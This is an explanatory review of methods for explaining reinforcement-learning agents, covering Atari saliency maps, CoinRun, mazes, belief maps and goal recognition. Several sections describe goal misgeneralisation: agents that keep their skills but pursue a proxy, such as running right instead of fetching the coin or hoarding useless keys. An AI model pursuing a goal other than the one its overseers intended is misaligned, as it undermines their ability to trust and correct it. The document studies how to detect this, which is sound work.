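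A hindsight answer can still be a poor explanation of the original choice. As far as anyone could tell when the player passed, an immediate shot had a 50% chance of scoring. In hindsight the probability is 100%, because the shot would have scored, but he could not have known that when he decided to pass.

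## Atari agents: what saliency maps show and how they were tested

We can calculate how likely an agent would be to reach a goal if it were made to take an action, without finding out why it chooses that action. Saliency maps are meant to explain the choice itself by highlighting parts of the agent's input, such as a key cabinet in a camera image. Researchers have mostly tested them on agents that play Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen.

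Causal graphs are hard to apply to Atari agents that see only pixels, because these agents provide neither an exact model of the environment (such as a dynamic Bayesian network) nor inputs that people can interpret. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that earlier explanations of agents' policies assumed both.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

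The quickest way to make a saliency map is to use gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how fast the network's output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The resulting maps are often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that this is because a gradient can point towards images that would never occur in the game.

Their own method removes information instead. It blurs a small patch of the current frame I, runs the network again, and measures how much the output changes. The blurred frame is:

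I′ = I × (1 − M) + blur(I) × M

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades towards its edges. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the agent becomes less certain of where the ball is. The agents in this study have two outputs, a policy and an estimate V of future reward, so each patch gets two scores:

S_policy = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

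S_value = ½ × (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π(I) is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into action probabilities. The double bars mean squaring the change in each score and adding up the squares. The frames are 80 × 80 pixels and the program tests every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map requires 256 blurred copies of a frame.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on networks for which they knew what the maps should show. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. Control networks got random pixels there. In all three games, both kinds of network played at or above human level, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Their saliency maps clearly differed, because the networks given useful hints relied on those pixels. In a survey of 31 students, 11 picked the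 control agent as the more robust Breakout player after watching plain videos, and 18 did so after seeing the maps.

A saliency map can expose a shortcut, but it can also be misinterpreted. In Pong, the map of a strong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball, while the agent set up a winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to its opponent. They may be right, but the agent also has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent might barely react to a blurred ball because it remembers the ball's path. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested their conclusion directly.

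### Isolating the chosen action

The blur formula adds up changes across all actions, including those the agent didn't choose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows why this is a problem with a chess position in which a program moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the move, but earlier methods highlight it because removing it makes every move worse.

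Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action â is:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ over a of exp Q(s, a)

The drop in this share after the perturbation, Δp, measures how far the change affects the chosen action in particular. The method then looks at the other actions, calculates their shares without â, and measures how much these shares shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they stay the same. The final score combines the two measurements:

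K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

An invented example shows how the formulas differ. Suppose a network outputs 2, 1 and 0 for three actions, so the agent takes the first. For simplicity, the same numbers serve as raw scores in the blur formula and as Q-values in the others. The table includes a formula by Rahul Iyer's group, which subtracts the chosen action's new Q-value from its old one.

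| Effect of hiding a patch | New outputs | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer's group | Puri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions look worse | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action looks worse | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| A rejected action looks better | 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

If all three actions look equally worse, the agent's preferences don't change, and only SARFA gives the patch a score of 0.

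SARFA is meant to give lower scores to patches that affect rejected actions, but here it scores the last patch almost the same as the one before it. That may not be a flaw. In the chess position, a black pawn makes an alternative bishop move unattractive. Puri and colleagues want the map to leave the pawn out because it doesn't affect the chosen move, but the pawn explains why the program didn't play the alternative.

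Puri and colleagues also gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with blur maps and 25% with maps from the formula of Iyer's group. Puri and colleagues write that the maps from Iyer's formula were slightly better than no map, but their reported results show the opposite. A map that highlights irrelevant pieces can therefore be worse than no map. The study measured how useful the maps are to players, but it didn't test whether they show what the program relied on.

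### From bright patches to testable claims

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers were using saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour. They made 46 such claims, all about Atari games. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also included an explanation of the behaviour, for example that a racing agent recognises dawn by the colours of the sky and gets ready for a new race.

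Only three of the 46 claims came with further evidence. In one, maps suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to its usual route. The agent behaved as it had in training and left the pellet uneaten. None of the eight claims that Atrey and colleagues took from Greydanus and colleagues had such a test, including the one about the Pong opponent. Other claims were too vague to test. One paper stated that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

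Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a fixed form:

{objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

Atrey and colleagues then test the claim by changing the game instead of the picture. Blurring a patch produces a screen that the game could never show, and the network may respond to it in ways that have little to do with normal play. To avoid this, they use ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher move an object or set the score and then draws the screen as usual. The change must leave the concept in question intact, so a researcher testing a claim about tunnels can move a tunnel but not close it. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should move with the tunnel.

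The researchers trained one agent for each of two games and made three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blur maps, and object maps, which are made by hiding a whole object and measuring the change in Q-values.

### What happened in Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. People usually interpret this as showing that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways while keeping the tunnel open. The highlight became weaker when the tunnel moved to the left and stronger when it moved to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the left, but the original pattern did not return.

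The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. But the test compared saliency maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in new places even if the map doesn't show it.

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

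The agent collected less reward, mostly because it died earlier, and the size of the loss depended on how the score was changed. The score's brightness on the saliency map stayed close to its normal pattern in every version. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, since changing it affected play, but it did not show which changes would reduce reward the most or what the agent used the score for.

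For object maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. According to the paper's text, only one of the four correlations is significant, but its detailed results show three as significant. All four are weak, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Part of the correlation may also be artificial, because when an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues set the saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward, which lowered both numbers.

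The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them, because close enemies seemed brighter on the saliency maps. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object maps showed no consistent pattern. One of the five enemies was brighter when close (correlation of −0.28 with distance), another was slightly brighter when far (0.12), and the others showed no relationship. (The paper prints −0.298 for one of these three, but only −0.030 fits its p-value.) On blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close (correlations between −0.19 and −0.32), so the impression had some basis.

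The correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience mostly disappeared when Atrey and colleagues intervened to move the enemies. Distance no longer had a detectable effect for any enemy with object maps, and it had a weak effect (−0.13) for only one enemy with blur maps. Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play, perhaps position on the board, may have produced the original correlations. The other four enemies were salient less often and provided less data, so the test could have missed a small effect. As in Breakout, the test concerned the maps, not whether the agent runs away from an enemy that suddenly appears next to it.

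Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, not explanation. That seems right for claims about tunnels, aiming and avoidance, which go well beyond what blurring a patch can show. The hint pixels were a simpler case because the only question was whether the network used that part of the screen.

### Do the maps depend on what the agent learned?

Even the claim that bright pixels matter to the network needs checking. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on agents for four games, using 1,000 screens from each game. The first test was a sanity check that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. A program replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and makes a new map each time. If the map hardly changes,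 it doesn't depend much on what the agent learned.

Most methods passed, but randomising the output layer had little effect on the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues. This is a serious weakness because the output layer most directly influences which action the agent takes. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the saliency formula. Blacking out patches instead of blurring them made little difference, but measuring the effect on only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the output layer. This supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues.

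For a second test, Huber and colleagues hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map is faithful, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured this separately for the Q-value and for the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the state's general value. They also hid the screen in two ways, with black or with random noise. The table shows the areas for the advantage, with randomly generated maps as a baseline:

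| Game | Black: blur map | Black: SARFA | Black: random map | Noise: blur map | Noise: SARFA | Noise: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA beat the random maps in every game when the test covered the screen with black and lost to them in every game when it used noise. The results vary widely between screens, but the reversal clearly happened because this version of SARFA used black patches to make its maps. When Huber and colleagues switched it to blurring, it did well in most games on the noise test and fell to about the level of random maps on the black one. A map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change, and pixels that are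 important under one kind may not be important under another.

No method did well on all the measures. SARFA was best for the advantage, at least with black patches, and blacking out squares was often best for the Q-value. In the examples Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the in-game score, whereas the other methods regularly did. The score reflects how well a game is going but is little help in deciding whether to turn left or right. A method that measures the advantage is better suited to explaining why the agent turned left.

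### Recent work: whole objects and whole training runs

Later studies often use saliency to judge agents. Saulières describes one in which agents' maps became more similar to human gaze as training progressed. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares maps with the task-relevant pixels in simulated control tasks with altered images. Its agent scored 0.57 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while two earlier methods scored 0.46. Such scores are evidence about the agent only if the maps are faithful. A method that outlined every moving object would also match the relevant pixels, regardless of whether the agent used them.

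Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to address these problems by changing how researchers use the maps. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in an object, such as the paddle, and average that total over 50 screens. They use the same screens throughout training, so any change in the average comes from the network's weights.

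They also compare agents under controlled conditions, repeat the main results with gradient and blur maps, and test behaviour. In Breakout, for example, they changed the colours of the bricks and the score display to see which learning algorithms still performed well. Across Atari games, a custom version of Pong and simulations of human movement, they report that agents with different profiles also behaved measurably differently. In the movement simulations, the profiles helped them identify agents that relied too much on a redundant sense. Like Atrey and colleagues, they hold that a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature, so they also test behaviour.

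### Gradients of the environment instead of the agent

Gradients can also go through a model of the environment, and then they answer a different question. The feature scores in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, which leave out the agent's policy, are of this kind. If f is the network that predicts the next state, the importance of feature i is the average size of the gradient:

Iᵢ = E[ |∂f(s, a) / ∂sᵢ| ]

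In CartPole, the pole's angle came out as the most important feature, and for a lunar lander it was the horizontal position. The survey counts these results as correct because they agree with known physics.

Another experiment in the same survey shows how an explanation that leaves out the policy could mislead. A pole-balancing agent received eight extra numbers that revealed the best action during training but became noise afterwards. Its average return then fell from 416 to 15, so it had clearly relied on them. Because the extra numbers don't affect the pole, an explanation based on an accurate model of the pole's physics would give them no importance and miss the agent's main reason for its actions. A gradient through the policy could detect this reliance, much as the blur maps detected the hint pixels.

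The survey's evidence of stability is also weak. The variance of the importance scores between neighbouring states was 0.003 for the pole and 0.023 for the lander, compared with about 0.075 for random attribution. These are reductions of 96% and 68%, which average 82%. The survey describes the baseline as giving uniform importance to all features, but such scores would never change, so their variance would be zero, lower than both results. The reported 0.075 is close to 1/12, or 0.083, the variance of numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so the baseline probably gave each feature a new random score every time.

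Almost any systematic method would be more stable than that baseline, including one that always gave the same wrong answer. Gradients of the policy, or maps made by perturbing its inputs, would have been a more informative comparison. Stability also isn't always desirable. An agent that pushes left on one side of a threshold and right on the other may rely on different features in two neighbouring states, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

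In this experiment, the policy and the model of the environment are separate networks, and the policy doesn't use the model. According to the survey, explanations from causal models faithfully reflect an agent's reasoning because they come from the model used to make its decisions. That could be true of an agent that plans with its causal model, but the reason doesn't apply to this agent.

### One turn in Ms. Pac-Man, explained twice

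Suppose an agent in Ms. Pac-Man reaches a junction with a ghost to the right and turns left. A saliency map highlights the ghost. An explanation by goal probabilities might give the agent's chance of reaching the next junction alive as 95% if it turns left and 40% if it turns right (both figures are invented).

The map shows that the agent's output changes when the ghost is blurred, but not whether the agent is fleeing. In this game, the player can eat ghosts for a short time after swallowing a special pellet, so a highlighted ghost may be a threat or a target. The formula squares the change, so the map doesn't show its direction. An explainer could add that blurring the ghost lowers the probability of turning left from 90% to 50%, for example, but the listener still wouldn't know whether turning left was a good idea. The map could look the same if the agent avoided ghosts that were harmless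 at that moment. The map for the value output comes closer to showing consequences, because it shows which pixels affect the reward that the network predicts. But it doesn't specify any event, and the prediction may be wrong.

The goal probability gives the consequences of turning left, as "77% against 36%" does for the delivery robot, but it would be just as accurate for an agent that had never noticed the ghost. Greydanus and colleagues describe partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents whose saliency maps showed them following the corridors and not the ghosts. They then found that these agents received no penalty for being caught. If such an agent turned left because of how the corridor looked, "95% against 40%" would make it seem cautious when it wasn't.

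The two explanations come from interventions at different points in the same chain:

game state → screen → network → action → outcome

A saliency map shows how the network's output changes when the screen is blurred. This provides some causal evidence about the agent, although only for one screen and one kind of change. A goal probability measures how an action affects the outcome when the action is set from outside with do(a). Setting the action this way cuts its connection to the screen and the network, so the probability contains no information about why the agent would have chosen that action. A causal graph of the environment also lacks this information, even if all its arrows are correct.

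An engineer could study the whole chain by moving the ghost in the game, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar. If the ghost moves to the left-hand passage, turning left becomes the dangerous choice and the goal probabilities should reverse. If the agent still turns left, it was not avoiding the ghost, even if the ghost was the brightest thing on the saliency map.

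## CoinRun and Blackjack: whether the reported goal drove the choice

An accurate and causally valid goal probability may have played no part in the agent's choice, as with the delivery robot that took the risky short cut because of discounting. The same can happen when both routes are uncertain. Suppose one route offers a 90% chance of a reward of 1 that arrives 20 steps later, and another offers a 50% chance of the same reward three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are:

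0.9 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.109

0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.365

An agent that maximises discounted reward takes the second route. Anyone who hears both percentages will notice that the agent didn't choose it for its chance of success. In the game CoinRun, by contrast, an explanation based on goal probability would have fitted the agent's choices throughout training.

### CoinRun: to the coin, or just to the right?

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent dies, gets the coin or reaches 1,000 steps.

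In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

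Langosco and colleagues plot how often this happened but don't state the rates. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. That may sound like a fairly good coin collector, but a scripted player that did nothing except move and jump to the right got the coin in 55.50%, because coins often lie on the way. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for it. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall for ever, with the coin in plain view behind it. (The paper promotes a company's proprietary remedy, but these figures don't depend on it.)

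Suppose somebody had watched the agent during training and explained, "It went right because that will probably get the coin." The probability would have been accurate, since the agent usually did get the coin, and causally valid, since going right brought the agent to the coin. But "it went right because that will probably get it to the end of the level" has exactly the same probability, because the coin and the end were in the same place. More training runs could not have separated the two explanations. Even in the test levels, "this agent has a 59% chance of getting the coin" is accurate but gives the wrong impression of what the agent is doing.

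The agents have two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A success percentage calculated from the critic, for instance by the logarithmic conversion of Q-values, would therefore be high near the end wall even in a level with no coin.

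The actor had learned something different again. In one test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent kept going through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. This suggests that the agent was following a direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralisation, instead describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location.

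The coin may still have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often.

Another of their experiments shows how an explanation by sub-goals can go wrong. An agent in a maze collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests brings a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The explanation "It is fetching the key because a key raises its chance of opening a chest" would have fitted everything the agent did there. In the tests, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already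 had.

### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

More varied training makes the wrong goal less likely. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level were enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

Rare exceptions aren't always enough, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a simulated mouse searched a maze for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

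If the return from a level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result can therefore produce a mouse that heads for the corner. An explainer who checks a goal probability against the training levels would also have trouble telling which goal the mouse has, because "a 99% chance of reaching the cheese" would be about right whether the mouse looks for the cheese or the corner.

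Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used training methods that keep returning to levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the cheese then sees more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere. These methods usually needed fewer exceptions to work than standard training did, but they didn't always prevent the problem.

Some agents may not have a single goal for an explanation to report. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, and trained most of them a second time with a second object. They then gave each agent a choice of two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first over 100 runs. The choices were fairly consistent. If each object gets a score, the chance that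 an agent prefers A to B can be written as:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A lead of one point gives a 73% preference and a lead of two gives 88%. Scores of this kind correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the pairs that Brown and Young left out when calculating the scores.

Features from the first stage of training still attracted the agents after the second stage, even if the second object didn't have them. So the explanation "It is going to the red cross because that is its goal" could be incomplete for an agent that first learned to look for diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of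 objects, and only in mazes, so it is hard to predict which feature another agent will follow.

Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment could have the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that a robustly capable agent must have learned the true causal dynamics of its environment. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given. Two agents could share a correct causal graph, behave identically in training, and differ only in the goals they use the graph to pursue.

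### What went into a Q-value

Another approach is to record what an agent's values consist of while it learns them. Q-values alone don't show which future the agent expects, as Yau and colleagues showed with the two branches worth 2 each. Different odds and delays can also produce the same Q-value. For example, a 50% chance of a reward three steps later and a 45% chance two steps later both have a Q-value of 0.3645.

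Running the trained agent only shows what happens now, so Yau and colleagues add a second table during training, which they call a belief map. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) has one entry for every pair of state and action that the agent may pass through later. The entry is the expected number of visits to that pair, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

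H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The next state is s′, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The ordinary update for Q-values has the same form, with the reward in place of 1(s, a) and Q in place of H.

The map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying every entry by the reward for that pair, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

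Σ over x and b of H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b) = Q(s, a)

In this formula, x and b are a later state and action. Yau and colleagues prove that the equation holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. Both sides are then zero at the start, and every update changes them by the same amount. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

The equation alone cannot show that a map is right. With the two branches, a map that swapped one ending for the other would still give a Q-value of 2. The map is trustworthy because it is learned from the same experiences as the Q-values, through the same updates.

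Each of its entries is a probability only if there is no discounting and the agent can visit the corresponding pair at most once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entry for reaching the goal by the faster route would be 0.365, not 0.5. Without discounting, a square that the agent always crosses three times would have an entry of 3.

### Blackjack, CartPole and Taxi

Blackjack meets both conditions for the end of a game. The player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks"), and tries to beat the dealer without going over 21 ("going bust"). Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing, and used a discount factor of 1. After 500,000 games, the map for hitting on a total of 10 against a dealer's 7 showed that the agent expected to keep drawing cards until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

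Yau and colleagues also trained a weaker agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. When it had 7 against a dealer's 5, the weaker agent's map gave more weight to going bust after a hit than the well-trained agent's map did. They identify this as the reason the weaker agent stuck too early. Counting outcomes over thousands of this agent's games would have given an accurate chance of going bust, but that figure wouldn't have explained the agent's caution, as its own exaggerated estimate does.

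The pole-balancing task, CartPole, produced a different mismatch. Repeated simulations from the same starting position follow exactly the same path, but the map's expectations covered many states. The agent in this test received only one of 162 coarse descriptions of the cart and pole, so a single description covered many starting positions that led to different paths.

In Taxi, the map at first contained several routes on top of one another, including the outward and return journeys, and narrowed to a single shortest path as the run went on. When Yau and colleagues compared the best and second-best actions, they found two equally good routes in one state. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. (The paper gives the discount factor for this task as 1 in one place and 0.9 in another. With 0.9, distant squares would look faint on the map even if the taxi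 were certain to reach them.)

Neural networks start from random weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Yau and colleagues report that maps from networks still gave useful pictures of the agents' intentions. But they judged the pictures by how reasonable they looked, and didn't change the tasks to test whether the agents behaved as the maps implied.

A belief map would probably not have exposed the problem in CoinRun. In every training level, the coin and the end wall were both present at the rewarding moment, so a map would have listed situations with both without showing which one mattered. It would also have described the critic's values, which the actor didn't follow.

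### Expected outcomes, step by step

The belief map adds up all future time steps, so it can't show when the agent expects something to happen. Temporal policy decomposition, which Franco Ruggeri and colleagues proposed in 2025, predicts the expected outcomes separately for each future step. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and let pₙ be the chance that this reward arrives exactly n steps after the agent takes action a in state s. Then:

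Q(s, a) = Σ over n of γⁿ × pₙ

P(goal within H steps | s, do(a), then π) = Σ over n up to H of pₙ

One list of numbers therefore gives both the value that the agent compares and the goal probability that people ask about. For the two routes at the start, the lists have one entry each, 90% at step 20 and 50% at step 3. The explanation can then be, "The agent prefers a 50% chance in three steps to a 90% chance in twenty, because every step of delay reduces the value by a tenth." This is the actual reason for the choice if the agent chooses by Q-value.

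### Putting the decision into the causal model

This explanation names discounting as a cause, and a causal graph of the agent's surroundings couldn't do that, because the discount factor isn't part of the surroundings. Samer Nashed and colleagues address this by putting the decision process itself into the causal model. In a simplified version of the idea, the arrows run as follows:

state, rewards, transition probabilities, discount factor → Q-values → action

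The explainer can change one of the inputs, recalculate the Q-values, and see whether the agent would choose differently. For the two routes, that gives:

| Change | Slow route | Fast route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.365 | Fast |
| The reward doubles | 0.219 | 0.729 | Fast |
| The slow route always succeeds | 0.122 | 0.365 | Fast |
| The slow route takes 8 steps instead of 20 | 0.387 | 0.365 | Slow |
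| The fast route succeeds 10% of the time | 0.109 | 0.073 | Slow |
| The discount factor is 0.99 | 0.736 | 0.485 | Slow |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that the agent rejected the slow route for its delay, not its 10% risk of failure. The agent would not have taken that route even if success were guaranteed. The fast route's chance of success also matters, but the agent would switch only if it fell below about 15%.

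These are causes of the choice only if the agent works this way. For a program that plans ahead, an engineer can check the code. A trained neural network is harder to check, because the discount factor and the rewards shaped its weights during training but are not used afterwards. Changing the discount factor then has no effect until somebody retrains the network. "It chose the fast route because of discounting" may therefore be a good account of how the agent came to be this way, but the agent does no such calculation when it chooses.

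To find out what drove an agent's choice, researchers have to look inside the network or use a policy that people can read. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose network activates a "passenger pickup" concept that has no influence on what the car does, so an explanation that mentioned the pickup would look correct but be wrong. They borrow mediation analysis from economics and medicine to split the effect of a change into the parts that pass through each concept, any direct effect, and a remainder for interactions. A concept that transmits none of the effect should be left out of the explanation.

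*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. In a grid world with lava, the agent solved the task consistently, so its chance of reaching the goal was high. But the tree showed that the agent had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall without any reference to the goal. The paper also describes a test for goal misgeneralisation in which the goal and the lava were moved. A later tree solved these varied tasks and was still readable.

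### Reaching a goal and pursuing it

The chance that an agent will reach the coin and the chance that it is trying to reach the coin are different quantities, although "it is probably going for the coin" could refer to either. The second is the subject of goal recognition, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. With a list of candidate goals, Bayes' rule gives:

P(pursuing g | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | pursuing g) × P(pursuing g)

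Suppose an observer thinks a CoinRun agent is equally likely to be pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Suppose also that, in the training levels, an agent with either goal would go right 95% of the time. Watching it go right leaves the odds at 50:50, even after a thousand levels. Then the observer sees a level where the coin is behind the agent. An agent pursuing the coin would turn back 95% of the time, and one pursuing the right-hand end would do so 5% of the time. The agent keeps going right, so the probability that it is pursuing the coin drops to 5%. After a second such level, the probability is about 0.3%.

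The probability that an agent reaches a goal can be higher or lower than the probability that it is pursuing that goal. Over all the test levels, the agent from Armstrong and colleagues reached the coin 59% of the time while showing little sign of pursuing it. An agent that always turned towards the coin but fell into the lava would almost never reach the coin, even though it was almost certainly pursuing it.

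Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on the same rule. They compare how well a policy's behaviour fits an agent with some goal against how well it fits a "device", a fixed set of reactions with no aim. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward but its behaviour fits some goal better than it fits a device. They tested this on paths they constructed in a grid world. Paths that led to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. For paths that imitated a memorised route, with random wandering everywhere else, the probability was 7%. They acknowledge that in large environments the calculation soon becomes intractable and it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

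*Goal Recognition via Variational Causality* (Wen and Amado, 2025) combines goal recognition with a causal graph. The program is trained to reach every candidate goal, records the paths, and scores how strongly each action is connected with each goal. It then uses these scores and the Q-values from training to pick the goal that best fits the observed actions. Wen and Amado report better results than existing methods in every domain they tested.

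The connection scores, however, depend on how soon, how often and how consistently one event follows another in the practice runs, so they are not effects in the sense of do(a). The step that Wen and Amado call an intervention raises some of the stored scores for the observed actions but doesn't make an agent do anything.

Their method also assumes that the observed agent is rational, meaning that its actions belong to an optimal plan for its goal, so an agent that makes mistakes may appear to have a goal it doesn't have. Goal recognition in general can only identify goals on the list it is given. If the list for CoinRun contained "the coin" and "the end wall" but not "further right", the wall would look like a good answer until a test let the agent walk through the wall and it kept moving right.

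### Moving the goal

The most practical way to test a stated goal is to change something about it and see whether the agent's choice changes as the explanation implies. The explainer should write down the expected behaviour first. Suppose the delivery robot's display says that it is fetching the key in order to deliver the parcel:

| Change that the robot can detect | What it should do if the explanation is right |
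|---|---|
| The key cabinet is in another corridor | Drive to the new place |
| Somebody cancels the delivery | Leave the key |
| The door is already open | Drive straight in |
| Rubble blocks the room behind the door | Leave the key |
| The corridor has new paint | Fetch the key as before |

The first row changes a location, the second changes the value of the goal, and the next two change how the robot can reach it. The new paint colour is a control. If it also stops the robot from fetching the key, the robot may fail whenever it meets something unfamiliar, and the other results will mean little.

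The robot must be able to detect the change. If somebody secretly replaces the lock, a robot whose goal is to deliver the parcel will still fetch the old key. Changing the value of a goal is especially tricky because most trained agents don't receive the reward function as an input. Setting the coin's reward to zero after training would not affect a CoinRun agent, whatever goal it was pursuing. Such a change affects behavior only if the agent receives its goal as an input, plans with a reward function, or is trained further.

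Tests should also use situations where the rival explanations predict different behaviour. Randomly placed coins often lie on the way to the right, which is why the scripted player got more than half of them. Coins behind the agent distinguish the explanations much better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed their test well. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed, put the cheese in 122 positions, and mapped how well the mouse did for each one. The map showed where the mouse found the cheese and where it didn't, which a single average would have hidden.

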